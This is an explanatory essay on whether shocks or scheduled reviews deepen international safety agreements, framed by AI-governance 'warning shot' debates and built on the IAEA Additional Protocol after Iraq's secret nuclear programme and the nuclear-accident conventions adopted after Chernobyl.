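# Shocks and scheduled review as causes of deeper international safety agreements

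## What it means for a safety agreement to deepen

International safety agreements are treaties, protocols and declarations in which states accept limits or duties to reduce a danger they share, such as the spread of nuclear weapons, reactor accidents, epidemics or damage to the ozone layer. Many require little at first. For example, two neighbouring states might promise to send each other a yearly report on accidents at their chemical plants, with no inspections, no limits on what the plants may store and no penalty for a missing report. Twenty years later, inspectors from each state might be able to enter the other's plants at a day's notice. The agreement may have become stronger because a plant exploded or because one state caught the other hiding an accident. It may also have become stronger without anything going wrong, because it obliged both governments to meet every five years and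 reconsider the rules, and they tightened them at one of those meetings.

Many specialists in AI governance expect that a "warning shot", an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger believable, will finally bring governments to agree. Older agreements offer a way to check whether stronger rules have to wait for a shock.

### Depth, and how it differs from size

A treaty can look demanding without changing what states do, so the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define an agreement's depth as how far it makes states act differently from how they would have acted without it. For a pollution treaty, depth is the cut the treaty requires, measured against the pollution that would have occurred with no treaty. Because nobody can observe that level of pollution, Downs and colleagues suggest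 estimating it from the situation on the day of signing or by continuing the trend of the preceding years. They admit that both methods are crude.

Downs and colleagues illustrate the measure with arms control agreements. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of land-based intercontinental missile launchers. The United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had begun. The follow-up agreement, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Both sides could keep such promises easily. The later START agreement cut warheads by about 40 percent, a large change against either stand-in. Even there Downs and colleagues hesitated, because the Soviet system that had produced the earlier trend was gone and no one could say with confidence what would have happened without the agreement.

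So a good compliance record is poor evidence of depth. They compare this to a school orchestra, which can rehearse less and still play few wrong notes if it chooses easier music.

Downs and colleagues also give a reason why shallow agreements do not deepen by themselves. In their model, two states begin with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to equal cuts. Both gain from the cuts, but each could temporarily gain more by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get larger, this temptation grows faster than the benefit, and the threat of retaliation is what deters cheating. With the values they chose, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a cut of 5 percent, while retaliation that never ends supports a cut of at most about 37 percent. These figures depend on the assumptions, but wherever states can profit from cheating, a stricter version of an agreement should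 need stronger enforcement than the version it replaces.

Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars of what Downs and colleagues call the managerial school found that states mostly keep their agreements without being threatened. They attributed most lapses to vague texts, weak administrations and economic upheaval, which they thought better procedures, aid and openness could remedy. Downs and colleagues conceded that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Such changes may therefore help explain a stronger treaty that seems to result from a disaster or a review meeting. For example, a cheap substitute for a dangerous product can make governments willing to accept limits that they refused a few years before.

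Depth is also separate from the number of members. If fifty more states join the agreement on chemical plants, it covers more plants, but each state's duties stay the same. Downs and colleagues suggest that many deep agreements have few members because a small group of states with little reason to cheat can set a higher standard and enforce it. They do not claim to know whether states must choose between strict rules and wide membership.

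### The forms that deepening takes

Deepening is a later change that adds duties, inspection powers or tighter limits to an agreement, or to the set of agreements around it. Governments can make such a change through several legal and political instruments, and their choice of instrument largely determines who the change applies to.

| Form | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Normally only the states that ratify it | In 2005 the parties to a convention on protecting nuclear material in international transport extended it to domestic storage and to nuclear facilities |
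| New protocol | Only the states that join it | The Kyoto Protocol set numerical emission limits for certain developed countries, where the parent climate convention had merely encouraged restraint |
| Sister treaty | Only the states that join it | After the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, states wrote a separate convention on warning each other of nuclear accidents |
| Wider reading of existing powers | Every state already under the rule | After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reaffirmed the agency's right to inspect undeclared sites |
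| Binding adjustment | Every party, without new ratification | Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone, can speed up the phase-out of a chemical it already controls |
| Political declaration | No state in law | At Bletchley Park in 2023 governments declared a shared concern about the risks of advanced AI |

An agreement can deepen on paper without changing behavior, since a new limit may only record what industry was about to do anyway. Downs and colleagues judged even the early Montreal Protocol shallow because most of the cuts in emissions came before its ratification. States can also follow rules they have not formally accepted. The United States has never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, yet it follows most of the convention's provisions, as the political scientist Oran Young (2012) points out in *Sugaring off*. The legal form of a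 change is therefore only a first clue to its effect, which has to be judged by conduct.

### Why agreements stay as they are

Most agreements do not change if left alone, in large part because of their decision rules, which set who must agree before a change can be adopted and before it binds the parties. Many treaty bodies work by consensus, so a change passes only if no party objects, and the least willing government can keep the existing standard in place for everyone. States have a reason to accept consensus. In Young's account of bargaining over environmental rules, governments usually want the largest possible coalition, because nobody can force a state to honour its obligations and states that helped write the terms are more likely to respect them.

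Ratification adds a second barrier. A government that has agreed to an amendment must usually win approval for it at home, often from a legislature with other priorities. The 2005 amendment on nuclear material took almost eleven years to enter into force. A state that dislikes the stronger version can also decline to join it and remain a party to the old one. This leaves two sets of duties, and the stricter set may well apply to the states that least needed it.

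Changing an agreement's decision rules can make deeper commitments possible. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could block the panel's report, and members authorised sanctions only once in the agreement's history. Under the World Trade Organization, a panel report takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Downs and colleagues believe that states would not have accepted the more demanding trade commitments of the 1990s without this change. Other agreements use majority votes, or an opt-out rule under which a change binds every member that does not object by a deadline.

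Easier change is not always better. Young (2009), in *Institutional dynamics*, an article on how environmental agreements age, uses fisheries as an example. A fisheries body that cannot lower its quotas when stocks fall is useless, but one that rewrites them at the least sign of stress gives fishing fleets no rule to plan by. More generally, Young observes that agreements tend to become harder to change over time and stay in force long after specialists know they no longer fit the problem, and that when they do change, they often change in a burst.

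### Shocks, scheduled reviews and policy windows

A shock is a sudden, widely noticed event that shows a danger or a failure of existing rules. It may be a disaster, such as a reactor fire, or a revealed violation, which is the discovery that a state has secretly broken or evaded rules it had accepted. A scheduled review is a meeting or assessment that an agreement requires at set intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

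In real cases, shocks and scheduled review usually act together. An outbreak may strike while health rules are already being revised and revive a stalled draft. Governments may respond to an accident by committing to regular reviews, so that both the accident and the reviews contribute to a tightening ten years later. A routine scientific assessment can also produce the alarming discovery that acts as a shock. In *Institutional Dynamics* (2010), Young explains the course of environmental agreements by how well their internal features, such as flexibility, monitoring and funding, fit outside conditions, including politics and new technology. On that view, a shock is an outside force whose effect depends partly on the procedures already in place.

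The most widely used account of why change comes in bursts is by the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied the United States federal government in the 1980s. Kingdon described three largely independent streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to believe need action. The policy stream consists of proposals that experts work out, often for years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. A policy window is a short period in which the three streams coincide. Policy entrepreneurs, people with a proposal and the persistence to promote it, try to join the streams before the window closes.

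Kingdon noted that some policy windows open on a schedule, as when a law comes up for renewal, and others without warning, as when an airliner crashes. In *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, Howlett (1998) developed this into a scale from routine windows, which procedure opens, to random ones, which crises open. Scheduled reviews fall near the routine end and shocks near the random end, although Howlett was writing about national politics. Howlett tested the idea on six issues in the Canadian parliament between 1977 and 1992, including acid rain, nuclear power and capital punishment. Mentions of all six rose and fell in regular cycles and tracked scheduled events such as the speech that opens a session, though often weakly. Howlett found no random windows. This is weak evidence against the importance of shocks, because the test detects regular cycles, and a series with regular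 cycles can still contain a rare burst that matters more than all the routine debate. The nuclear series spans the accidents at both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The study also measured parliamentary discussion rather than the adoption of new treaty duties.

Research on disasters gives a better idea of what a shock can do. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared the political aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Kingdon had called such events focusing events, a term that Birkland (2018) considers too broad in its original form. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, harms a particular place or group or reveals possible future harm to it, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at virtually the same time. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) adopt this definition in *During Disaster*. A revealed violation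 can meet the definition even if it has injured nobody. A slow epidemic fits it badly, and DeLeo and colleagues conclude that even COVID-19 was not a focusing event in the classic sense, because it unfolded over months and experts had expected something like it.

Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which ones will have an effect. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in the United States Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings repeatedly draw attention but seldom change the law, because each camp quickly promotes its own account of the problem. Many disasters prompt no serious mobilisation, and DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single events rarely opened a window for policy change, while repeated experience of the same failure did. They add that a new law does not prove that anyone has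 learned anything, since many such laws only increase funding for existing programmes.

Attention alone does not produce a decision. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later work that splits Kingdon's window in two. In the agenda window, a problem is matched with a proposal, though one recent revision holds that even this yields only a commitment to act. In the decision window, politicians bargain over adoption, and vetoes and party numbers affect the outcome. The distinction fits treaties well. A disaster can bring ministers to a conference within weeks and lead them to promise stronger rules, but governments must still reach consensus on the text and ratify it. A scheduled review guarantees a meeting, with delegates and an agenda, but it cannot guarantee that any government will want a deeper agreement.

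### Patterns over the life of an agreement

Over decades, these episodes form a trajectory, and Young distinguishes five patterns. Young's book pairs each with a case, which Vieira (2012) lists in a review in *Earth System Governance*. In progressive development, an agreement keeps getting stronger (the ozone agreements). In punctuated equilibrium, it changes in short bursts between long periods of stability (the Antarctic treaties). In arrested development, it runs into obstacles that become permanent (the climate agreements). In diversion, it departs sharply from its original purpose (whaling). The fifth pattern is collapse, and the case is the northern fur seal agreement, which dated from 1911 and had long been considered a model of success when it fell apart in 1984 and 1985.

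Young's patterns describe the shape of an agreement's history, and the cause has to be found case by case. Reviews do not necessarily cause progressive development, and shocks do not necessarily cause punctuated equilibrium. Steady growth may have begun with a shock, and a burst of new rules may follow years of quiet drafting. Young chose the five cases to illustrate the patterns, so they cannot show how common each pattern is. Arrested development still deserves particular attention, because anyone who argues that shocks or reviews deepen agreements has to explain why duties stayed the same after some disasters and review meetings.

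### Four questions for every case

Asking the same questions about each case makes such different histories easier to compare. Did the change add a duty to report, a right to inspect, a lower limit, or only new wording? How long did it take to get from the trigger to adoption, and from adoption to legal force? Whom does it bind, and did the states that caused the concern accept it?

The last and hardest question is what would probably have happened without the trigger. The proxies that Downs and colleagues use for depth are useful here too. Earlier drafts, budgets, industry plans and governments' stated positions help show where negotiations stood the day before the accident or conference, and where they had been heading. If negotiators already had a nearly finished text, the shock may have changed the date of the agreement more than its content.

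## A revealed violation: Iraq and the IAEA Additional Protocol

In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), had been secretly developing a nuclear weapon. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that widens inspectors' access in any state that signs a version of it. The discovery alone may not explain the new powers, because in the six years between the two events North Korea and South Africa presented inspectors with new problems, IAEA staff devised and tested new methods, and the negotiations nearly failed.

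### What inspectors could see before 1991

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which the IAEA uses to check that they do not turn nuclear material into weapons. Each state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement and declares its uranium and plutonium. Inspectors then measure the material and compare the results with the state's records. They can find that declared material is missing, but not that the state has undeclared material elsewhere.

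On paper, such an agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material. In practice, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002), inspectors could enter only the sites a state had declared and, within them, only the areas with declared work on plutonium or certain kinds of uranium. Several officials who worked under these limits describe them in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from a United States government laboratory. Jacques Baute, who later led the IAEA's team on Iraq, traces the limits to a belief among governments that any state that had joined the treaty would keep its word. The agreements did let the IAEA request special inspections of other places, but officials avoided this because a request would have implied that the state was cheating. The board also held that staff should not use intelligence that only some member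 states could supply.

Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad, had hundreds of buildings. Inspectors visited two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, in areas covering little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. They came every April and November, and Baute points out that Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for other work between visits. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq surrounded the centre with earth banks some 30 metres high to defend it against air attack, and these also kept inspectors from seeing what lay behind them. Every part of the weapons programme began at Tuwaitha, largely in a newer area where no safeguards inspector had ever been.

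### What the inspectors found in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and lost the war that followed. In April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire and required Iraq to declare all material and equipment it could use for nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors could now go anywhere in the country without warning, question anyone and demand any document. In its first declaration, on 18 April, Iraq denied having any material usable in weapons.

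The first team arrived in May and found bombed buildings that the Iraqis had already stripped of equipment. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, inspectors noticed an electricity supply far too large for that purpose. Experts who had worked on the American bomb project of the 1940s studied the team's photographs and recognised a plant for electromagnetic isotope separation. This process uses magnets to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms so that the lighter atoms, which a bomb needs, land apart from the heavier ones. The United States had abandoned the method when it found a cheaper one. Iraq had made almost all of the equipment itself, so there were few foreign purchases to trace.

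In June a second team set out to find the magnets. Iraqi authorities kept the inspectors out of one military camp for three days, and the equipment was gone when the inspectors got in. The team then went to another camp without notice. While guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment.

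On 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and declared nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. In September inspectors seized a progress report on the design of a nuclear weapon from a building in Baghdad, and Iraqi authorities held them in the car park for three days and nights while television crews broadcast the scene. The Washington Institute puts the cost of the programme at 10 to 15 billion dollars and its staff at about 20,000. Iraq had declared one of the thirty sites where nuclear work had taken place.

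The discovery followed a military defeat and a ceasefire that gave inspectors exceptional rights, and it owed little to ordinary safeguards. Baute believes the IAEA could have learned part of the truth in the late 1980s. Iraq had been trying to buy gas centrifuges, another means of enrichment, from abroad, and signs of this had appeared in public sources and reached some intelligence services. But nobody pressed the IAEA to look, and governments did not share what they knew. The violation therefore continued for years without affecting the rules.

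### Repairs under existing rules, and two harder cases

The board started with powers the IAEA already had. In 1992 it reaffirmed that special inspections could extend to undeclared sites, and it asked states to report new plants much earlier. States had normally been required to submit a plant's design at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, by which time the building might be nearly complete. Under the new rule, modified Code 3.1, the duty begins as soon as the state decides to build the plant or authorises its construction, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The change needed no new treaty because the rule is part of the technical arrangements attached to each safeguards agreement. By 2002 Iran was the only state that had not accepted it.

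North Korea soon tested the power of special inspection. Its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and inspectors asked to swab surfaces at a plutonium plant. North Korean officials agreed, apparently without knowing how much the swabs could show. Analysts found plutonium whose composition did not match anything North Korea had declared, and signs that it had separated plutonium three times, not once as it had declared. Early in 1993, IAEA staff showed the board satellite photographs of a suspected waste site that North Korea had buried and planted with trees. The board supported a special inspection, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plants, but inspectors still had not entered the site, even though the right to special inspections had been reaffirmed.

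Rich Hooper, a statistician who took part in the inspections in Iraq and South Africa and later managed the safeguards reform, considers the board's willingness to look at the photographs more important than its vote. From then on, staff could routinely use information from governments and other outside sources.

South Africa was more cooperative than Iraq, but the IAEA's member states still wanted assurance that its declarations were complete. It had secretly built and dismantled nuclear weapons before joining the NPT in 1991. South Africa had kept 15 years of detailed records of its enrichment plant, which Hooper's team used to reconstruct the plant's operations with hand calculators and estimate how much bomb-grade uranium it could have made. Forensic laboratories in several countries checked the age of the documents. In March 1993 South Africa disclosed the former weapons programme and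 gave inspectors a written promise of access to any place and any person.

IAEA staff in the office of Hans Blix, the director general, drew on these inquiries to distinguish correct declarations from complete ones. A declaration is correct if the state has what it lists, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Before 1991 inspectors had checked only correctness. They now needed a way to check completeness in countries that had neither lost a war nor volunteered to open their records.

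### Programme 93+2

In the autumn of 1991 Blix had enlarged the IAEA's standing group of safeguards advisers from 14 members to 20 and asked it for ways to make safeguards more effective and efficient. The group reported in April 1993, giving general advice, such as that states should be more transparent. In December the board approved a plan for staff to work out the technical, legal and financial implications. Staff named the plan Programme 93+2 because they intended to finish it in two years, before the NPT's parties met in 1995 to decide whether to extend the treaty.

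Hooper, who ran the programme, thinks its most important task concerned environmental sampling, the search for microscopic particles that nuclear work leaves on surfaces and in soil, water and plants. Inspectors had already used the technique in Iraq, but the board would not treat that as a precedent. People at the IAEA used to say of the Iraq work, "this isn't safeguards, this is disarmament." About a dozen states therefore supported field trials, and staff collected samples in and around many kinds of nuclear facility to show that the technique worked under ordinary conditions. Any board member could read the full results in Hooper's office, but only the Iranian and Israeli representatives came.

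Staff split the measures by legal authority. Part 1 covered what the IAEA could do under existing agreements, such as taking environmental samples wherever inspectors already had access. In June 1995 Blix told the board that he would start on Part 1, and the board took note, which amounted to approval. The measures in Part 2 needed a new legal basis. Several governments thought that special inspections already gave the IAEA all the authority it required. Hooper answers that the main obstacle was knowing where to go, rather than getting in, and that nothing in the existing agreements obliged states to provide that information.

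### From draft to approval

Staff spent another year discussing drafts of Part 2 with governments. In the summer of 1996 the board set up a negotiating committee open to every IAEA member and every state with a safeguards agreement, and about 75 states took part. The July session failed because delegations had expected to spend the first week on procedure and had not brought their technical experts. The October session went so badly that staff doubted there would be any agreement.

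Diplomacy outside the committee rescued the negotiations. President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl, and the heads of the American and German delegations then visited other governments to seek compromises, without telling the IAEA's staff. When the committee met again in January 1997, one of the two delegation heads would raise a difficulty and the other would offer wording to resolve it. The committee had essentially settled the text by the end of the month, and the board approved it on 15 May 1997.

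The protocol omitted some of the lessons of Iraq so that states would agree to it. Much of Iraq's secret programme had run on dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and weapons uses, so staff wanted states to report trade in it. Western European governments objected, partly because European law guaranteed the free movement of goods among them, and staff dropped the idea before the committee met. A later attempt to cover the manufacture of a few sensitive materials, including tritium, failed because Belgium, Canada and others resisted it. Staff also dropped a proposed right to interview individuals, which clashed with constitutional protections in many countries. Hooper still regards dual-use equipment as the biggest gap in the system.

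### What the Protocol adds

A state with an Additional Protocol has to describe far more than its nuclear material. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* lists research and development, every stage of the fuel cycle from mines to waste, and all the buildings on a nuclear site. States also report the manufacture and export of listed nuclear equipment. If such rules had applied at Tuwaitha, Iraq would have had to explain the use of every building or lie about it, and inspectors can check what a state declares against satellite images, export records and samples.

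Inspectors can also ask to visit locations, which the Protocol calls complementary access. The Model Protocol requires at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there, two hours is enough, and in exceptional circumstances they can give less. Away from nuclear sites and mines, they generally need a specific question or inconsistency to resolve, and the state may take steps to protect commercial secrets. The IAEA can also name a place that the state has not declared and ask to take environmental samples there. A state that cannot grant this access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means, for instance at a neighbouring location.

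These powers fall well short of what inspectors had in Iraq, and Baute worries when newspapers describe the Protocol as allowing access anywhere at any time. Baute thinks a state will accept the Iraqi conditions only if forced to. The technology is also limited. In 2002 the Washington Institute estimated that air and soil sampling over a wide area could detect a small enrichment plant from about 30 kilometres at most, which is little help in a country three times the size of France. The Model Protocol allows such sampling only after the board has approved the procedures.

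### Which states have accepted it

No state has to sign the Additional Protocol. The IAEA (2025) counted 144 states with a Protocol in force in mid-2025, of which 138 also had comprehensive safeguards. Guinea and Somalia have since joined, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which would make 146. At the end of 2024, 47 states had comprehensive safeguards but no Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

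The IAEA can reduce routine inspections in a state that has joined the Protocol once it concludes that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. It has reached that conclusion for 75 states and, according to the European Union, is still evaluating 63 others. This incentive and diplomatic pressure probably explain much of the growth in membership since 1997, because few of the states that joined had suffered a shock of their own.

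Brazil is the most outspoken of the states that have stayed out of the Protocol. According to the disarmament initiative Hiroshima for Peace, it objects to turning a voluntary measure into the standard for all safeguards. Brazil and its neighbour Argentina, which has no Protocol either, already inspect each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency. Egypt has long refused to take on further duties while Israel remains outside the NPT. Algeria signed in 2018 but had not brought its Protocol into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Syria has never resolved questions about its past nuclear activities, and in September the European Union (2026) was still urging it to conclude a Protocol.

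Saudi Arabia has no Additional Protocol, and its proposed nuclear agreement with the United States would not close the gap that Iraq exploited. Inspectors could arrive at two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Short notice would do little to help them find secret work elsewhere.

The countries whose programmes had prompted the reform have a mixed record of accepting the Protocol. South Africa concluded one in 2002, and Iraq brought one into force in 2012, under a different government. North Korea never accepted one and announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003.

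### Iran

In another exposure, satellite photographs drew attention in 2002 to two nuclear sites under construction in Iran. Iran signed a Protocol in December 2003 and applied it provisionally until February 2006, but never ratified it. It resumed provisional application in 2016 as part of a nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. In February 2021, after the United States had abandoned the deal, Iran ended provisional application and stopped following modified Code 3.1. The IAEA has had no complementary access in Iran since then.

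On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its basic safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, the United States joined on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. The IAEA estimated that Iran then held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and has been unable to verify this stock since. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September 2025 on steps to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November, the same day the board adopted a resolution asking for fuller reports on Iran. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

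Inspectors have since seen only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. They have never visited the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran first disclosed in June 2025. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that they were due there on the day the first strikes began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is. If Iran had been applying modified Code 3.1, it would have had to submit the plant's design when it decided to build.

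Four Western governments complained that Iran was ignoring repeated calls to apply its Protocol (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). On 27 October, the UN Security Council discussed the board's referral of Iran (Latvian Foreign Ministry, *Statement at UN Security Council Briefing on Non-proliferation*, 2026). Iran told the IAEA in November that it would not discuss monitoring under threat of attack. On 19 November, the same four governments accused Iran of stonewalling and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

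The 2002 exposure helped lead Iran to accept deeper duties, but Iran was free to drop them when the political bargain behind them broke down. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 were also shocks, and so far inspectors have less access than before.

### Did the discovery in Iraq cause the Protocol?

Hooper is certain that Iraq convinced governments of the need for stronger safeguards. The content of the Protocol supports this, since the duty to describe every building on a site responds directly to what happened at Tuwaitha. The change in the board's attitude also supports it, because before 1991 the board did not even want staff to look at intelligence. The main evidence comes from officials who may overrate the importance of events they took part in, but the dates they give fit their account.

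The six-year delay is only weak evidence against Iraq as a cause of the reform. In Kingdon's terms, Iraq supplied a problem and political will, but there was no finished proposal to adopt. Advisers took until 1993 to produce general recommendations, and staff took until 1995 to turn them into specific measures and show that these worked. The 1995 conference gave the staff a deadline, and they delivered their report to the board in time. Governments had no such deadline for accepting the result, and the legal text took two more years and a telephone call between two heads of government. Without that call, the reform might well have stopped at Part 1.

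If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, the 1995 conference would still have met, South Africa would probably have joined the NPT, and North Korea would still have had to open its plants under its safeguards agreement. But Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection in Iraq, recalls that the IAEA could use satellite photographs and advanced particle analysis in North Korea because of its work in Iraq. Without these tools, inspectors might have accepted North Korea's declaration. South Africa alone would have made a weak case for new powers, because it cooperated even though inspectors lacked them.

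Some reform was likely even without the shock of 1991. Scientists had already been developing environmental sampling for years, and providing design information earlier would have been a small burden for most governments. Wider declarations and access to undeclared places were less likely. European governments opposed parts of the package even after Iraq's violation was revealed, and they seem unlikely to have offered the rest without that revelation. Iraq's programme would also have continued, and its purchases abroad might eventually have exposed it, so a shock might have come later, perhaps after Iraq had built a bomb.

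## Three reactor accidents and what followed each

Governments took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol after the discoveries in Iraq, but they adopted two new treaties within five months of the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant. Two other serious reactor accidents, at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979 and at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, led to no new treaty. Governments worked through the IAEA each time, which makes the three accidents easier to compare than disasters in different fields.

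### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, cooling failed in a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and part of the core melted. Faulty equipment and operators' mistakes made the failure worse. The plant released very little radioactivity and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area, according to The Option Space, a newsletter that has published lessons for AI from past crises.

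The reforms that followed were mostly American. After a presidential commission reported, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed its rules on operator training and emergency planning. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which it funds. INPO sets operating standards, inspects its members' plants and compares their performance, so the managers of a badly run plant face pressure from other companies as well as from the regulator.

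Other countries studied the accident, and many changed their own training and emergency plans. The IAEA reassessed its safety standards, which remained voluntary. In 1982 it began sending teams of experts to review how individual plants were run, but only when the host country asked.

No government pressed for a treaty. The Option Space explains that the harm stayed inside the United States, American authorities could correct the failings themselves, and the accident pointed to no missing international rule. The last point needs some qualification, because in 1979 no global treaty obliged a government to warn its neighbours of a nuclear accident, although nobody abroad had suffered from the lack of one.

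In February 1982 the IAEA's board asked for a study of how countries could help each other after a nuclear accident. The experts who met that June warned that an accident near a border could seriously affect the neighbouring country, and they wanted neighbours to agree in advance on which events to report. Their work led to two sets of voluntary IAEA guidelines, *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) and *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). Neither document mentions Three Mile Island, so it is unclear whether that accident prompted the work.

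### Chernobyl, 1986: two treaties in five months

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material across much of Europe, and the Soviet government at first tried to conceal the accident. The drafting dates below come from the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the report that presented the draft treaties to governments. The dates of entry into force come from a 1998 IAEA Bulletin article by two agency officials.

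| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 1986 | Reactor 4 explodes |
| 28 April | Workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detect abnormal radiation, and Moscow admits to an accident under Swedish pressure |
| 21 May | The IAEA's board decides to have experts draft two agreements |
| 21 July to 15 August | Experts from 62 states write both texts in Vienna and approve them by consensus |
| 25 August | Soviet officials begin to disclose the full extent of the damage |
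| 22 September | The board commends the texts to governments |
| 26 September | A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopts both conventions |
| 27 October | The Early Notification Convention enters into force |
| 26 February 1987 | The Assistance Convention enters into force |

The experts finished drafting ten days before the Soviet disclosure. They did not need to know why the reactor had exploded, because they were addressing the Soviet government's failure to tell its neighbours about the accident, which had been obvious since April.

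The conventions also avoided most of the delay that ratification usually causes. Both needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and a state could consent simply by signing. Argentina's expert objected that a government could bind itself by mere silence, and he saw the small number of states required as a worrying sign of the interests behind the text.

According to The Option Space, governments probably could not have acted so fast without the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member, and it might well have stayed away from a conference called by Western governments. The agency also had both nuclear engineers and lawyers who could draft treaties.

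### How much of the text already existed

The 1985 guidelines defined a reportable event as an actual or possible release of radioactive material that had crossed or might cross a border and that could be of "radiological safety significance". Article 1 of the Early Notification Convention uses nearly the same definition, including that phrase. The guidelines also listed what a government should tell its neighbours: the facility, the time and nature of the accident, how it might develop, the characteristics of the release, the weather and water conditions that would spread it, monitoring results and protective measures. Article 5 repeats this list and adds the cause of the accident and the predicted behaviour of the release over time.

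The Assistance Convention draws on the 1984 guidelines in a similar way. A state that asks for help directs the work on its own territory, while the helpers' leader keeps immediate control of their staff and equipment. The convention also takes from the guidelines a rule that makes the state receiving help, not the helpers, responsible for damage the helpers cause. Argentina criticized this rule in 1986.

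The negotiators left out some of the most practical advice in the 1985 guidelines. Under the guidelines, a neighbouring state was to be told immediately if a plant's emergency plan called for alerting the local authorities and the emergency zone around the plant extended into that state. The convention has no such provision. Iran wanted it at least to mention advance planning for emergencies, but the United States objected.

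Chernobyl therefore changed the legal force of these rules more than their content. The experts of 1982 had asked for a model that neighbouring countries could choose to use, and four years later governments made much of it binding on every state that joined. The Soviet Union had taken part in the 1984 meeting that wrote the guidelines on warning neighbours, yet in 1986 it admitted nothing until Swedish workers had detected the fallout. Without the accident, the guidelines would probably have remained voluntary for years.

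### What the conventions require

A state that has joined the Early Notification Convention must immediately warn, directly or through the IAEA, any country that an accident may affect. The duty covers all nuclear reactors, including military ones, as well as fuel plants, radioactive waste, transport and nuclear power sources in space. Sweden's expert pointed out that no multilateral agreement had imposed such obligations before.

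But the government that has to report, which may be the one that least wants to, judges for itself whether a release is likely to cross a border and whether it could matter to another country's safety. The convention sets no numerical threshold. Italy wanted states to report every significant release, whether or not it crossed a border, and refused to join the consensus on this point. Switzerland proposed a simpler test, under which a government that took measures to protect its own people from radiation, such as evacuating a town, would have to tell other countries as well, whether or not it expected the release to cross a border.

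Nuclear weapons caused the longest dispute. Argentina, France, India, Japan and others wanted the convention to cover every accident that could affect another country. Until the day before the compromise, the American expert had instructions to oppose even an implicit reference to weapons, on grounds of national security. The chairman then suggested a new Article 3, under which states "may notify" others of accidents that the convention does not cover. China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States indicated that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily. India's expert still objected, arguing that if such accidents were as unlikely as the nuclear powers claimed, a duty to report them would hardly burden them.

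The Assistance Convention is broader in scope but requires less of states. A state that receives a request for help must quickly say whether it can provide any, and on what terms, but it does not have to send anything.

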